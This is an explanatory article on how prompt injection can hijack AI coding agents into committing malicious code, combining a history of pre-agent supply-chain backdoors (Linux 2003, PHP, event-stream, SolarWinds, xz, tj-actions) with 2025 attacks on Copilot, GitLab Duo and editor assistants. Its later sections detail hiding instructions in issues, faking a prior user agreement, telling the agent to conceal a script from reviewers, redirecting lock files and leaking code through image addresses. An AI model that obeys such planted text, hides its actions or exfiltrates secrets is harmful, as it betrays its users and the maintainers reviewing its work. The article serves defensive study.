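# Hijacked coding agents that commit malicious changes to codebases

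## How text in a repository can become a commit under a trusted name

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to read a codebase, edit its files, run commands and often commit or propose the result. Much of what the agent reads comes from people outside the project, and any of them can try to plant instructions there. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and an agent that follows the planted instructions as if its user had given them is a hijacked agent. It acts for the outsider with its owner's permissions. If those permissions cover changes to code, the outsider can get a malicious change into a project under the name of a developer, a company's bot or the project's own automation.

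### From an edit to a release

Tidewell is an invented example, a small web application that sports clubs use to take court bookings. Its code is in a repository on the hosting site GitHub. A repository is a folder of files together with the history of every change to them, which a program called Git keeps. Each entry in that history is a commit, a change with a stated author and committer. The committing program fills in both names as text, so on their own they are weak evidence of who made the change. Ana and Tomasz are Tidewell's maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes.

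Ana wants to fix a bug that shows summer bookings an hour late. She starts a branch, a separate line of commits, so that her unfinished work doesn't affect the default branch. When the fix is ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the default one (GitLab, a rival host, calls it a merge request). Tomasz can then see the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks and a line-by-line view of the changed files in one place, as GitHub's *About pull requests* describes. He reads the changed lines, approves and merges. A stranger can do nearly all of this too, but he can't merge. He copies the repository to his own account (the copy is called a fork), commits his change there and opens a pull request from it.

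Continuous integration (CI) workflows run the automated checks. A CI workflow is a job that the repository runs on events such as a new issue, pull request or release. One of Tidewell's workflows runs the tests on every pull request. Another starts when Ana publishes a release. It runs the build script, fetches outside libraries according to the lock file (a generated file that fixes the exact version and source of every dependency), packs the result and uploads it to where the clubs download their updates. GitHub creates a workflow token for each job, a temporary credential that works only for that repository and expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. If the workflow's permissions allow it, a job can use this token to push commits.

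### What a coding agent does in a session

Suppose Ana gives her next bug to a coding agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and Ana's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it responds with a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of calls, and by then the edited files are on Ana's disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes that company's agent in much the same way, with three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, acting, and verifying the result.

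An attacker can exploit this cycle because the text an agent reads is appended to its next prompt. In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to the project's README file, so the model first calls a tool to print the README, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt. If Ana tells her agent to fix issue 41, the issue's text enters the prompt in the same way, whoever wrote it, and so do the comments under it and any web page the agent opens while working. Some tools add text before the model requests any. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that when a user asks the agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code about an issue, the editor adds relevant files from the open project to the question.

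### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The items in a prompt have labels. Bolin lists four roles from highest to lowest priority (system, developer, user, assistant), and many systems also label tool output. Ideally, a model would treat text labeled as tool output only as information and never follow instructions in it.

The labels reach the model as part of the same stream of text that they are meant to divide. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older weakness of websites in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's value to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the value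 as a command. A language model cannot separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should limit what a misled model can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

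Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally represent role labels. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace left by the labels. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output and applied the classifier. How the messages sounded outweighed their new label. Across four open models, the classifier gave them a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool output.

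This carried over to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the wording around it. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the model's activations least resembled those for user text, and 70 percent of the time when they resembled them most. The internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism in the largest commercial systems is still unknown. In a separate test by the same researchers, plain injected commands succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of cases on every model except one small one, where the rate was 26 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute the models' refusals to memory of known attack patterns. If they are right, a low success rate for familiar attacks is poor evidence of how a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

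### Five steps from a stranger's text to a club's server

Back to Tidewell. An attack of this kind needs five things to happen in order, and it ends at the first that does not.

An outsider writes the text and needs to put it somewhere the agent will read, which is easy on a public repository. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in CI workflows against an attacker who can only open pull requests from a fork and comment on issues. He cannot push to the main branch or access the project's secrets. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) distinguishes READMEs, which maintainers write and visitors' agents read, from issues, which anyone can write and the maintainers' own agents read, often with write access. An issue can also contain text that GitHub does not display but an agent still receives, so a maintainer's agent may act on text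 that the maintainer did not see on the page.

Next, an agent has to read the text. A person may direct the agent to it, as Ana did with issue 41, or an event may start the agent. A triage agent, which labels, deduplicates or answers new issues, typically starts whenever someone files one. Some deployments filter what the model receives, or wait for a maintainer to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval blocks every attack they study. But a maintainer who sees an innocent-looking bug report will probably approve the run, which exposes the agent again.

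Then the agent must obey the text, and its tools must permit the requested action. Obedience is hard to rule out, since the purpose of an issue is to tell somebody what to change. Nakibly and Babo found a case in a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Its owner has a coding agent implement feature requests that the bot files as issues on users' behalf. One such request was for a new command that would also award the requester a million points, with that part hidden from reviewers. The request relies only on the agent treating it as a specification, as the owner set the agent up to do, and not on any technical flaw.

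To get the change into the repository, the agent now needs a credential with write access, or a person who commits the agent's edits along with her own. A malicious commit on a side branch generally doesn't affect Tidewell's users until somebody merges it, so if the default branch accepts only reviewed pull requests, the attacker still has to get the change past Tomasz. If the agent can push directly to the default branch, it doesn't need his approval. Automated tests may not help either. To prevent endless loops, GitHub does not start new workflows for most events caused by a workflow token, so a test job that normally runs on every push would not run when a hijacked agent pushes with that token.

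Last, the change must reach users before anyone notices it. Tidewell's clubs get it with the next release, if they update. A website that deploys automatically after each merge has no such delay. A malicious build script can do damage even sooner, because it runs on the machine of every contributor who builds the project, whether or not there is a release.

### Whose name is on the commit

How hard each step is depends on where the agent runs and whose credentials it uses.

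Ana's agent runs in her terminal and works on her files, using her Git settings and her login. Unless the tool adds a note, the commit carries only Ana's name. Tomasz has known her for years, so he reads the commit as he would her own work. The attacker needs Ana to lead the agent to the planted text, and she may be watching when the agent acts on it. But an agent with Ana's login may be able to write to every repository that she can.

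A hosted agent runs on a provider's machines and has its own bot account. Commits from GitHub's hosted Copilot agent name Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and since March 2026 they have also linked to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A reviewer is therefore trusting both the product and the colleague who asked for the work. GitHub lets only people with write access assign tasks to this agent, confines it to a single branch and requires a human to review and merge its pull requests. By default, then, an outsider has to deceive a person as well as hijack the agent. A project can also run the agent automatically in response to events, in which case GitHub ignores events from accounts without write access unless the owner turns that protection off.

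An agent in a CI workflow acts with the workflow token. GitHub ties that token to an app it installs on the repository, so a push made with it comes from the project's automation rather than a particular person. The agent can run unattended, and if the workflow lets anyone trigger it, an outsider can start a run by filing an issue. The permissions in the workflow file determine whether the agent can then change code. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These figures show how common the arrangement is, but not how many projects are vulnerable, because a file that refers to one of these actions may still restrict who can trigger it or what it can write.

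In all three settings, the agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone without its legitimate authority induces to use that authority on their behalf.

### Malicious changes and stolen secrets

A hijacked agent might harm Tidewell's codebase by adding a backdoor, which is code that gives someone hidden access or control, such as a login route that accepts one extra password. It might weaken a check, for example by leaving out a condition so that any member can read all the others' bookings. Or it might alter a build file so that the next release fetches the attacker's copy of a library.

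Stealing secrets is a different outcome from committing malicious code. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) also separates the two, with inserting backdoors and vulnerable code in one class of attacker goals and stealing source code, passwords and keys in another. Attackers seem to go after secrets more often. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, 19 were attempts to steal credentials or other secrets from the agent's environment. Requests for a hidden code change, like the one to the game bot, were rarer.

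The two still belong together, because a thief who obtains a credential with write access can push the malicious commit himself. A workflow token lasts a few hours at most, but a maintainer's long-lived access key may work for months. Tidewell's clubs would end up with the same backdoor whether the thief or the agent committed it. But in a theft the agent never writes the malicious code, so a maintainer who scrutinises every change the agent proposes would not find it.

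## Malicious commits before coding agents, 2003 to early 2025

People put malicious code into software under trusted names long before coding agents existed. Six attacks and one academic experiment provide a baseline for judging attacks that hijack coding agents.

### Forged names at Linux and PHP

In 2003 the Linux kernel developers kept their code in a system called BitKeeper, with a copy in another system, CVS, because some of them disliked BitKeeper (Freedom to Tinker, *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, 2013). On 4 November someone apparently broke into the CVS server and edited a file directly. The edit appeared in the log under the name of kernel developer David Miller, with a message about correcting an earlier mistake.

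The edit added two lines to a function that programs call when they need to wait for something. The lines appeared to check whether root, the user with full control of the machine, had passed an odd combination of options. But they used a single equals sign, which assigns a value in C, instead of the two needed for a comparison, so any program that called the function with those options became root. Larry McVoy's company, BitMover, produced the CVS copy and checked the files after each transfer. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, reported on 5 November that this check had flagged the file. He hadn't yet realized what the lines did, but other developers on the mailing list worked it out within about two hours, and he agreed. The main repository never contained the change, and Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* lists the altered code as never released.

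The attack on PHP, a programming language used on web servers, also relied on a false name. On 28 March 2021 someone pushed a commit to the language's Git server under the name of its founder, Rasmus Lerdorf. The commit message described the change as a typo fix and included an instruction for automated checks to skip it, according to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021). The new code looked for a certain word at the start of a header that browsers send with each request and executed whatever followed it, so anyone who knew the word could have run code on any site using that version.

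A developer noticed the first malicious commit during routine review, a couple of hours after the push, according to the maintainer Nikita Popov in *PHP's Git server hacked to add backdoors to PHP source code*. Timestamps in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021) put Popov's revert a little over five hours after the push. The attacker then restored the backdoor with a second commit in Popov's name, and another developer removed it again. In his first notice, *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021), Popov attributed the commits to a compromise of the server, and the project moved to GitHub. He withdrew that explanation in April, according to *PHP’s Git Server Compromised* (2021), and how the attacker got in remained unconfirmed.

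### A handover and a build server

In 2018 an attacker gained access to event-stream, a popular package on npm (the main registry for JavaScript code), by asking its author, Dominic Tarr. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* reconstructs the approach. On 5 August a user calling himself Antonio Macias published a harmless package, flatmap-stream, and then proposed that event-stream use it. An account named right9ctrl offered to help Tarr, who accepted and gave the account contributor status on GitHub and full publishing rights on npm. By the time of the incident, Tarr himself no longer had publishing rights.

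The malicious code went into flatmap-stream, so little changed in event-stream's own files beyond a new dependency (an outside library that a project relies on). The code was obfuscated (made deliberately hard to read) and was meant to steal bitcoins. It went unreported for two and a half months, until a user named Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency on 20 November, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*. The first sign was an unexplained deprecation warning in a development tool in October. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the registry was notified on 26 November, and its security team removed flatmap-stream and the affected version of event-stream that day.

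SolarWinds sold Orion, a network management suite, to many large companies and much of the US government. Attackers got into the company's development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed, Krebs on Security (2021) reports. Their tool, which CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses, ran on the machines that compiled Orion. It checked every second for a running compiler, as SecurityWeek describes. When it found one building Orion, it replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original after the compiler finished. It also had safeguards against build failures, Cybersecurity Dive notes, because a failed build would have made the developers look for a cause.

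Reviewing commits could not have caught this, because the change existed only on the build machine during a build. The attackers removed the tool about six months before anyone realised it had been there, according to Vumetric's *SolarWinds malware was sneaked out of the firm's Orion build environment* (2021). SC Media reports that two customers had sent support inquiries that, in hindsight, seem to have been related, but SolarWinds did not recognise them as warnings. The security company FireEye uncovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems.

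### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a stranger could get a vulnerability past the Linux kernel's reviewers by hiding it in a useful fix. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* calls such changes hypocrite commits. Wu and Lu started with "immature vulnerabilities," places in the kernel where a flaw lacks only some condition to become exploitable. According to the University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, they used an analysis tool to pick three of these and find three minor but real bugs to go with them. They presented each patch as a fix for one of the minor bugs, but it also supplied the missing condition.

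In August 2020, the researchers emailed the patches to kernel developers under false identities. They sent five patches from two invented accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The first came from an address based on the name James Louise Bond, according to a later report from the kernel side quoted in Cook (2021). The researchers count three faulty patches, while Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota* counts four and adds that the maintainers rejected all of them. Both agree that no faulty patch entered the kernel. This is evidence in the reviewers' favor, but five patches are far too few to estimate how often they would miss a faulty one.

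The objections were mostly about consent. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics told the conference's chairs that the study had used the developers as human subjects. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable versions, banned the whole university from contributing (Tom's Hardware, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*). Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, conceding that they had studied the community without its consent.

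By then the kernel developers no longer trusted the university's older contributions either. They re-examined 435 commits, most of which had nothing to do with the experiment. A notice in the kernel's records had described commits from the university's addresses as made in bad faith. Machek (2021) quotes a message in which Kees Cook agreed that the notice should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board recommended an internal review process for such patches and a best-practice guide written with researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

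### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan, probably a pseudonym, sent the project's mailing list a harmless patch that added an editor settings file. More patches followed, and they still look fine in retrospect, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

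Starting in April 2022, two other posters, under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, so both people were probably invented to pressure Collin. Nobody has proved who was behind them. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first commit that Jia Tan merged alone to December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch.

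Most of the work that earned this trust was dull. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified the lines changed in every commit and found that Jia Tan had contributed more documentation and translation than source code. Such work needs little expertise and attracts little scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently, answered users, created the project's GitHub organisation and moved its website to GitHub. By March 2023 Jia Tan was building the releases. Przymus and Durieux think a language model would make this sort of credibility easier to build today, which is plausible, though their study doesn't test it.

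The attacker split the backdoor between two places. Most of its code went into the repository in February 2024, inside compressed files presented as test samples. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing, and a project note written before Jia Tan joined already explained that many of these files had been made by hand and had no readable source. Reviewers therefore had little reason to open them and no easy way to understand them.

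The part that activated this code was never in the repository. Maintainers of projects like xz publish release archives that contain the source and generated build files, which are normally not in the repository. Jia Tan's archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February, included an altered copy of one of these build files. Freund (2024) found in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the alteration was missing from the source downloads GitHub generates directly from the repository. Someone who read every commit or built xz from the repository would therefore not have encountered the working backdoor. Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed the compromised archives. The signatures were genuine because Jia Tan was a maintainer.

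When a Linux distribution built its package from the archive, the altered file unpacked the hidden code and linked it into liblzma. It did this only on certain systems and only during a package build, which Freund thinks was meant to hinder investigators. The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that manages services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, and the backdoor then replaced the function that checks a login signature. Whoever held the matching private key could run commands on the server without logging in.

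Early in March, bugs in the backdoor caused Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, to report problems in liblzma on Red Hat systems. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, then replaced the sample files with ones containing a corrected backdoor and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Meanwhile, systemd's developers were removing its link to liblzma for unrelated reasons, a change that would have defeated the attack. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* mentions speculation that this change hurried the attacker.

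Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor while investigating why remote logins on his Debian test systems used too much processor time. He also remembered some Valgrind errors. He traced the delay to the new version of the liblzma library, with which a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the project's own releases contained the backdoor. He warned the distributions on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the release of xz 5.6.0, and the public a day later. The compromised versions had reached mainly test and pre-release editions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

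Collin then had to review nearly three years of commits, and found eight malicious ones. His notes on Tukaani, the project's website, include a change in which a stray full stop disabled a security feature of the xz command. Git lists Collin himself as the committer of that change. He reported no signs of forged committer names, so he probably committed the sabotage without noticing it.

### Every version of tj-actions/changed-files at once

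In March 2025 an attacker reached thousands of projects through tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that those projects ran in their CI workflows. A GitHub Action is a reusable workflow step, and this one lists the files that a commit or pull request has changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Aqua Security's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files compromised*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, thinks the attacker may have got in through an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup (*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files*, 2025).

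The attacker made the malicious commit look like the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker added the commit to a pull request that the real bot had opened and the project had set to merge automatically. Projects usually call an action by a version tag, a label that points to one commit, and anyone with write access can move the label. Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066* records that the attacker moved all the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 to the malicious commit. Projects that used those tags therefore ran the malicious code the next time their workflows started, even if nothing in their own repositories had changed.

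That code printed the workflow's passwords and keys into its log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The security company StepSecurity discovered the compromise on 14 March because its monitoring software detected a workflow contacting an unexpected network address, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. According to Aqua Security's timeline, the action was isolated about eighteen and a half hours after the discovery.

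### Trust, hiding places and discovery

| Case | Identity used | How access was gained | File or stage altered | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | David Miller, forged | Apparent break-in to the server with the CVS copy | One source file in the copy | About a day | BitMover's file check, then developers on the mailing list |
| event-stream, 2018 | right9ctrl, a volunteer | The author handed over publishing rights | A new dependency | Two and a half months | A user, Ayrton Sparling |
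| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | The company's own product | Intrusion into the development environment | One source file, during compilation only | Build tool removed about six months before discovery | FireEye |
| Minnesota study, 2020 | Two invented contributors | None needed; patches sent by email | Small kernel fixes | Faulty patches never merged | Maintainers rejected the patches |
| PHP, 2021 | Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov, forged | Unconfirmed | Source code of the language | About five hours for the first commit | Developers reviewing new commits |
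| xz Utils, 2024 | Jia Tan, a real maintainer under a probable pseudonym | More than a year of useful work, plus pressure on the maintainer | Test files and a build file in the release archive | 33 days from release | Andres Freund, through slow logins |
| tj-actions, 2025 | The Renovate bot, forged | Possibly an earlier compromise of another action | The action's code and version tags | Less than a day after discovery | StepSecurity's network monitoring |

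The xz attacker worked for 28 months to earn trust before shipping the backdoor. An attacker who hijacks an agent that already has write access could skip that work. The event-stream attacker needed much less time, with about a month between the harmless package and the malicious one, because the project's author was willing to hand it over. In the three cases where attackers forged a name, they did nothing to earn trust, but somebody found the change quickly. The xz and event-stream attackers had authority that the projects had granted them, and their code lasted for weeks or months. This suggests that malicious code lasts longer when the attacker has real authority, but there are few cases, and the tj-actions attacker would probably have gone undetected for longer with a less conspicuous theft.

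In SolarWinds and xz, the attackers hid the decisive change in the build, where someone reading the source code would not see it. Installation scripts are another common hiding place. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) found malicious code in the setup script of about a third of 16,272 malicious packages. Of the packages with an identified trigger, nearly 96 percent activated on installation. These packages came from public registries, so the figures are weak evidence of how often attackers tamper with the build of an established project.

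Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, write that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to backdoor widely used projects. Review worked at PHP, and Linux kernel maintainers rejected the University of Minnesota's faulty patches. In other cases, the first clue was a side effect, such as a slow login or an odd warning, or came from a check that somebody had set up for another purpose.

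This record probably understates both the successes and the failures of review. Maintainers rarely write reports about the suspicious patches they reject, so many successes go unrecorded. Backdoors that nobody has found are also missing, and they may well be the ones with no side effects. Larger collections, too, include only malicious packages that somebody detected. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gathered 174 such packages from 2015 to 2019. *Supporting the Detection of Software Supply Chain Attacks through Unsupervised Signature Generation* (2020) put the typical lifetime of a malicious package at roughly 200 days, but that figure could cover only packages that were eventually caught.

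## The first demonstrations in 2025: from a public issue to a backdoored pull request

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that an outsider could plant instructions that made a victim's own AI assistant write malicious code. Unlike Jia Tan, the outsider did not have to earn trust first.

On 19 May 2025, GitHub released the Copilot coding agent as a public preview. A maintainer can assign it any issue, including one written by a stranger, and the agent opens a pull request with the code. This gave outsiders a convenient way to try to hijack it. The security company Trail of Bits published the most detailed demonstration of an attack on this agent, *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, in August 2025.

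### A request for Spanish and French

Trail of Bits wrote a small web application for choosing security vendors and put it in a public repository. Acting as the attacker, its researchers filed an issue that praised the application and asked for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained instructions that GitHub's page did not display. Then, acting as the maintainer, they assigned the issue to Copilot, which opened a pull request adding the two languages.

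The pull request also changed the lock file to give an address from which the application would download the attacker's copy of one legitimate library. That copy contained a backdoor that executed any command placed in a certain header of a web request, much like the PHP backdoor of 2021. The researchers ran the finished application on their own machine and used the backdoor to print its list of user accounts.

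The attack had to get past the maintainer twice and the agent once, and the researchers chose each detail to get past one of them. A maintainer will only assign the agent to a feature she wants, so the request had to be useful. She would also be unlikely to assign an issue if she could see instructions to an AI in it, so the instructions had to be hidden. HTML comments were an obvious hiding place, but GitHub already removed them before it passed an issue to Copilot, and some other methods left odd gaps on the page. The researchers found a kind of markup that GitHub hid from readers but only partly removed from the agent's copy.

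The researchers then had to get the agent to follow the planted instructions. They used a separate issue to ask Copilot to write down the prompt it had received. They learned that the issue's text arrived between labels, which the agent could not tell from similar ones typed by an attacker. They therefore made the planted text look like a further exchange with the user, in which the agent had already agreed to some extra steps. Trail of Bits thinks this apparent agreement makes a later refusal less likely, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about wording that resembles a user's message.

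The researchers also supplied a ready-made script, so Copilot didn't have to invent a backdoor or edit the lock file itself. The planted text presented the script as a security precaution that would fail if anyone learned of it, which gave the agent a reason to run the script and not mention it in the pull request. Copilot's firewall did not block the download because it allowed files from GitHub's own hosting service, where anyone can upload them.

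Finally, the maintainer had to merge the pull request. Translating an application plausibly requires a new library, and adding one changes the lock file, so the altered address was among changes a reviewer would expect. Trail of Bits says programmers rarely review lock files and even more rarely check each address in them, though it gives no figures.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack once, on its own repository. It reports no success rate, so Copilot may have complied on the first attempt or only after many. No unsuspecting reviewer judged the pull request. Trail of Bits left it online and invited readers to see whether they would have caught the attack, but someone who knows about the attack will read more carefully than a busy maintainer.

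### What GitHub filters now

Trail of Bits reports no response from GitHub. In November 2025, GitHub employee Zhade (2025) wrote in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure as possible* that the company tries to remove text hidden with special characters or HTML before the agent receives it. GitHub's documentation also describes a filter for hidden characters, but its example is the HTML comment, which GitHub was already removing when Trail of Bits designed its attack. Neither source mentions the markup that Trail of Bits used, so they don't confirm that GitHub now blocks it, though it may well do so.

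GitHub now also checks any new dependency against a database of known malicious and vulnerable packages. This would stop an agent from adding a package that somebody had already reported. It would probably not have stopped the Trail of Bits attack, because the pull request named a legitimate library and changed only its download address.

Orca Security found that issue text could still steer another Copilot product. When a developer opened a Codespace, GitHub's online development environment, from a malicious issue, the planted text could take control of Copilot and make it leak a privileged access token. GitHub worked with Orca on a fix. It is unknown whether real attackers have copied Trail of Bits' hiding method. Nakibly and Babo searched issues and pull requests only for HTML comments, so their survey would have missed it.

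### Hidden text in GitLab merge requests

GitLab's assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude models and answers developers' questions in a chat window. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes an attack that Legit reported to GitLab in February 2025, three months before GitHub released its agent. The researchers hid instructions in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in commit messages and in source code. Duo followed the instructions in all of these places. To answer a question, it read everything on the page, including text written by people the user didn't know.

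Planted text made Duo recommend code that included a malicious JavaScript package. It also made Duo describe a malicious merge request as safe, which could have misled a reviewer who asked Duo for a second opinion.

The researchers focused mostly on stealing data. Duo could read whatever its user could read, including private projects. The researchers hid instructions in a public merge request. When the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in it, Duo fetched code from a private project and encoded it in the address of an image. The victim's browser then sent the code to the attacker's server by trying to load the image.

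The theft only required the victim to ask Duo about a file containing the attacker's instructions. For a malicious suggestion to work, the victim also had to accept the code and commit it. A false verdict on a merge request helped the attacker only if a reviewer believed Duo and merged the request.

GitLab told Legit Security that it had fixed both the display of untrusted HTML and the prompt injection. The patch Legit Security describes stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to outside addresses, so attackers can no longer use them to steal code that way. It would not stop hidden text from influencing Duo's code suggestions or verdicts, and Legit Security gives no details of any change that would. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that GitLab had fixed the HTML bug but that the risk remained.

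### A backdoor from scraped posts

An attacker may not need access to the project's pages. Unit 42's *The Risks of Code Assistant LLMs*, from September 2025, covers assistants that run inside a code editor and let the user attach a file, a folder or a web address as context. The assistant receives the attachment as a message that comes before the user's own.

Unit 42 simulated a developer who had collected posts from the social network X and wanted a program to analyse them. The developer attached a sample to show the assistant the data's format. One post contained planted instructions, which the researchers had adapted from an earlier published attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The assistant wrote the analysis program and added a function that obtained a command from the attacker's server and executed it, disguised as a way to fetch more data.

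The planted text let the assistant choose both the programming language and the disguise. Trail of Bits' attack instead specified almost everything to make the agent more reliable, but it depended on knowing how the target project managed its libraries. An attacker who leaves these choices to the model can plant one text and wait for any developer to collect it. More attempts presumably fail this way, but Unit 42 gives no success rate either.

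The victim still had to attach the contaminated data, accept the code and run it. Running it would compromise her own machine, but the backdoor would reach a shared codebase only if she then committed the program. Unit 42 notes that an assistant with permission to execute commands might have run the backdoor with less involvement from her.

Unit 42 does not name the assistant or report a fix, so nobody can check whether this route is closed. Unit 42 thinks the weakness probably affects many products. It advises users to inspect what they attach, read the code before running it, and approve commands by hand where the tool allows it.

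### Does someone still have to merge?

In each of these demonstrations, malicious code enters a project only if a person accepts it. A skeptic can fairly say that open-source projects have always received malicious patches from strangers and can refuse to merge them. GitHub already requires a human to merge Copilot's pull requests, and according to GitHub's documentation, the person who asked Copilot for the work can't give a required approval. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's code until someone with write access reviews it and approves the run.

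Much of this objection still holds, because Trail of Bits and Unit 42 showed that an assistant would write a backdoor but did not establish whether an unsuspecting reviewer would approve it. But when a stranger opens a pull request, the maintainer knows that a stranger wrote the code. Here she requested the code herself, from a tool she chose to use, and all she saw from the stranger was a feature request. If she also consults an assistant that reads the same page, the Duo findings suggest that the attacker may be able to mislead that assistant too.

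*Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an earlier attack on Copilot that did not need a merge. The researcher adnanthekhan reported it to GitHub on 21 May 2025, two days after the agent's release. The attacker files a genuine feature request and waits for the maintainer to assign it to Copilot. In the few seconds before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker replaces the text with a version that also asks for a new CI workflow. The attacker then restores the original and deletes the record of the edit. The maintainer cannot see the planted instructions when assigning the issue because the attacker has not added them yet.

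Copilot committed the malicious workflow to its own branch, which was enough for the attack to work. GitHub trusts a branch inside the repository more than a fork, so workflows there can use the project's secrets and a workflow token with write access. GitHub required a maintainer to approve workflow runs that Copilot triggered, but not runs that other people triggered. The attacker could therefore start the workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch from his own account, which gave him the secrets and the token. The maintainer only had to assign Copilot a reasonable feature request, and later attacks on agents in automated workflows did not require a maintainer to assign anything.

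Boost Security's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes the same flaw, which the company found independently and reported in early June. It measures the gap before Copilot read the issue at about three seconds and recommends tying every approval to the exact version the approver saw. Within days of the first report, GitHub stopped outsiders from triggering such workflows, and it closed the gap in July. Since December, it has also used only the version of these workflows on a project's default branch, so a copy on a side branch has no effect.

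These fixes limit what an attacker can do with a hijacked Copilot, but they do not make Copilot harder to hijack. According to adnanthekhan, GitHub does not consider prompt injection alone a vulnerability, and he agrees that the person assigning the work must check what the agent will read. He adds that Copilot will still commit a malicious workflow if someone asks for one, and that developers who tire of approving its runs may automate the approval. The merge is therefore one of several points where a person or a rule has to stop the attack, and its usefulness as a safeguard depends on whether the other checks work.

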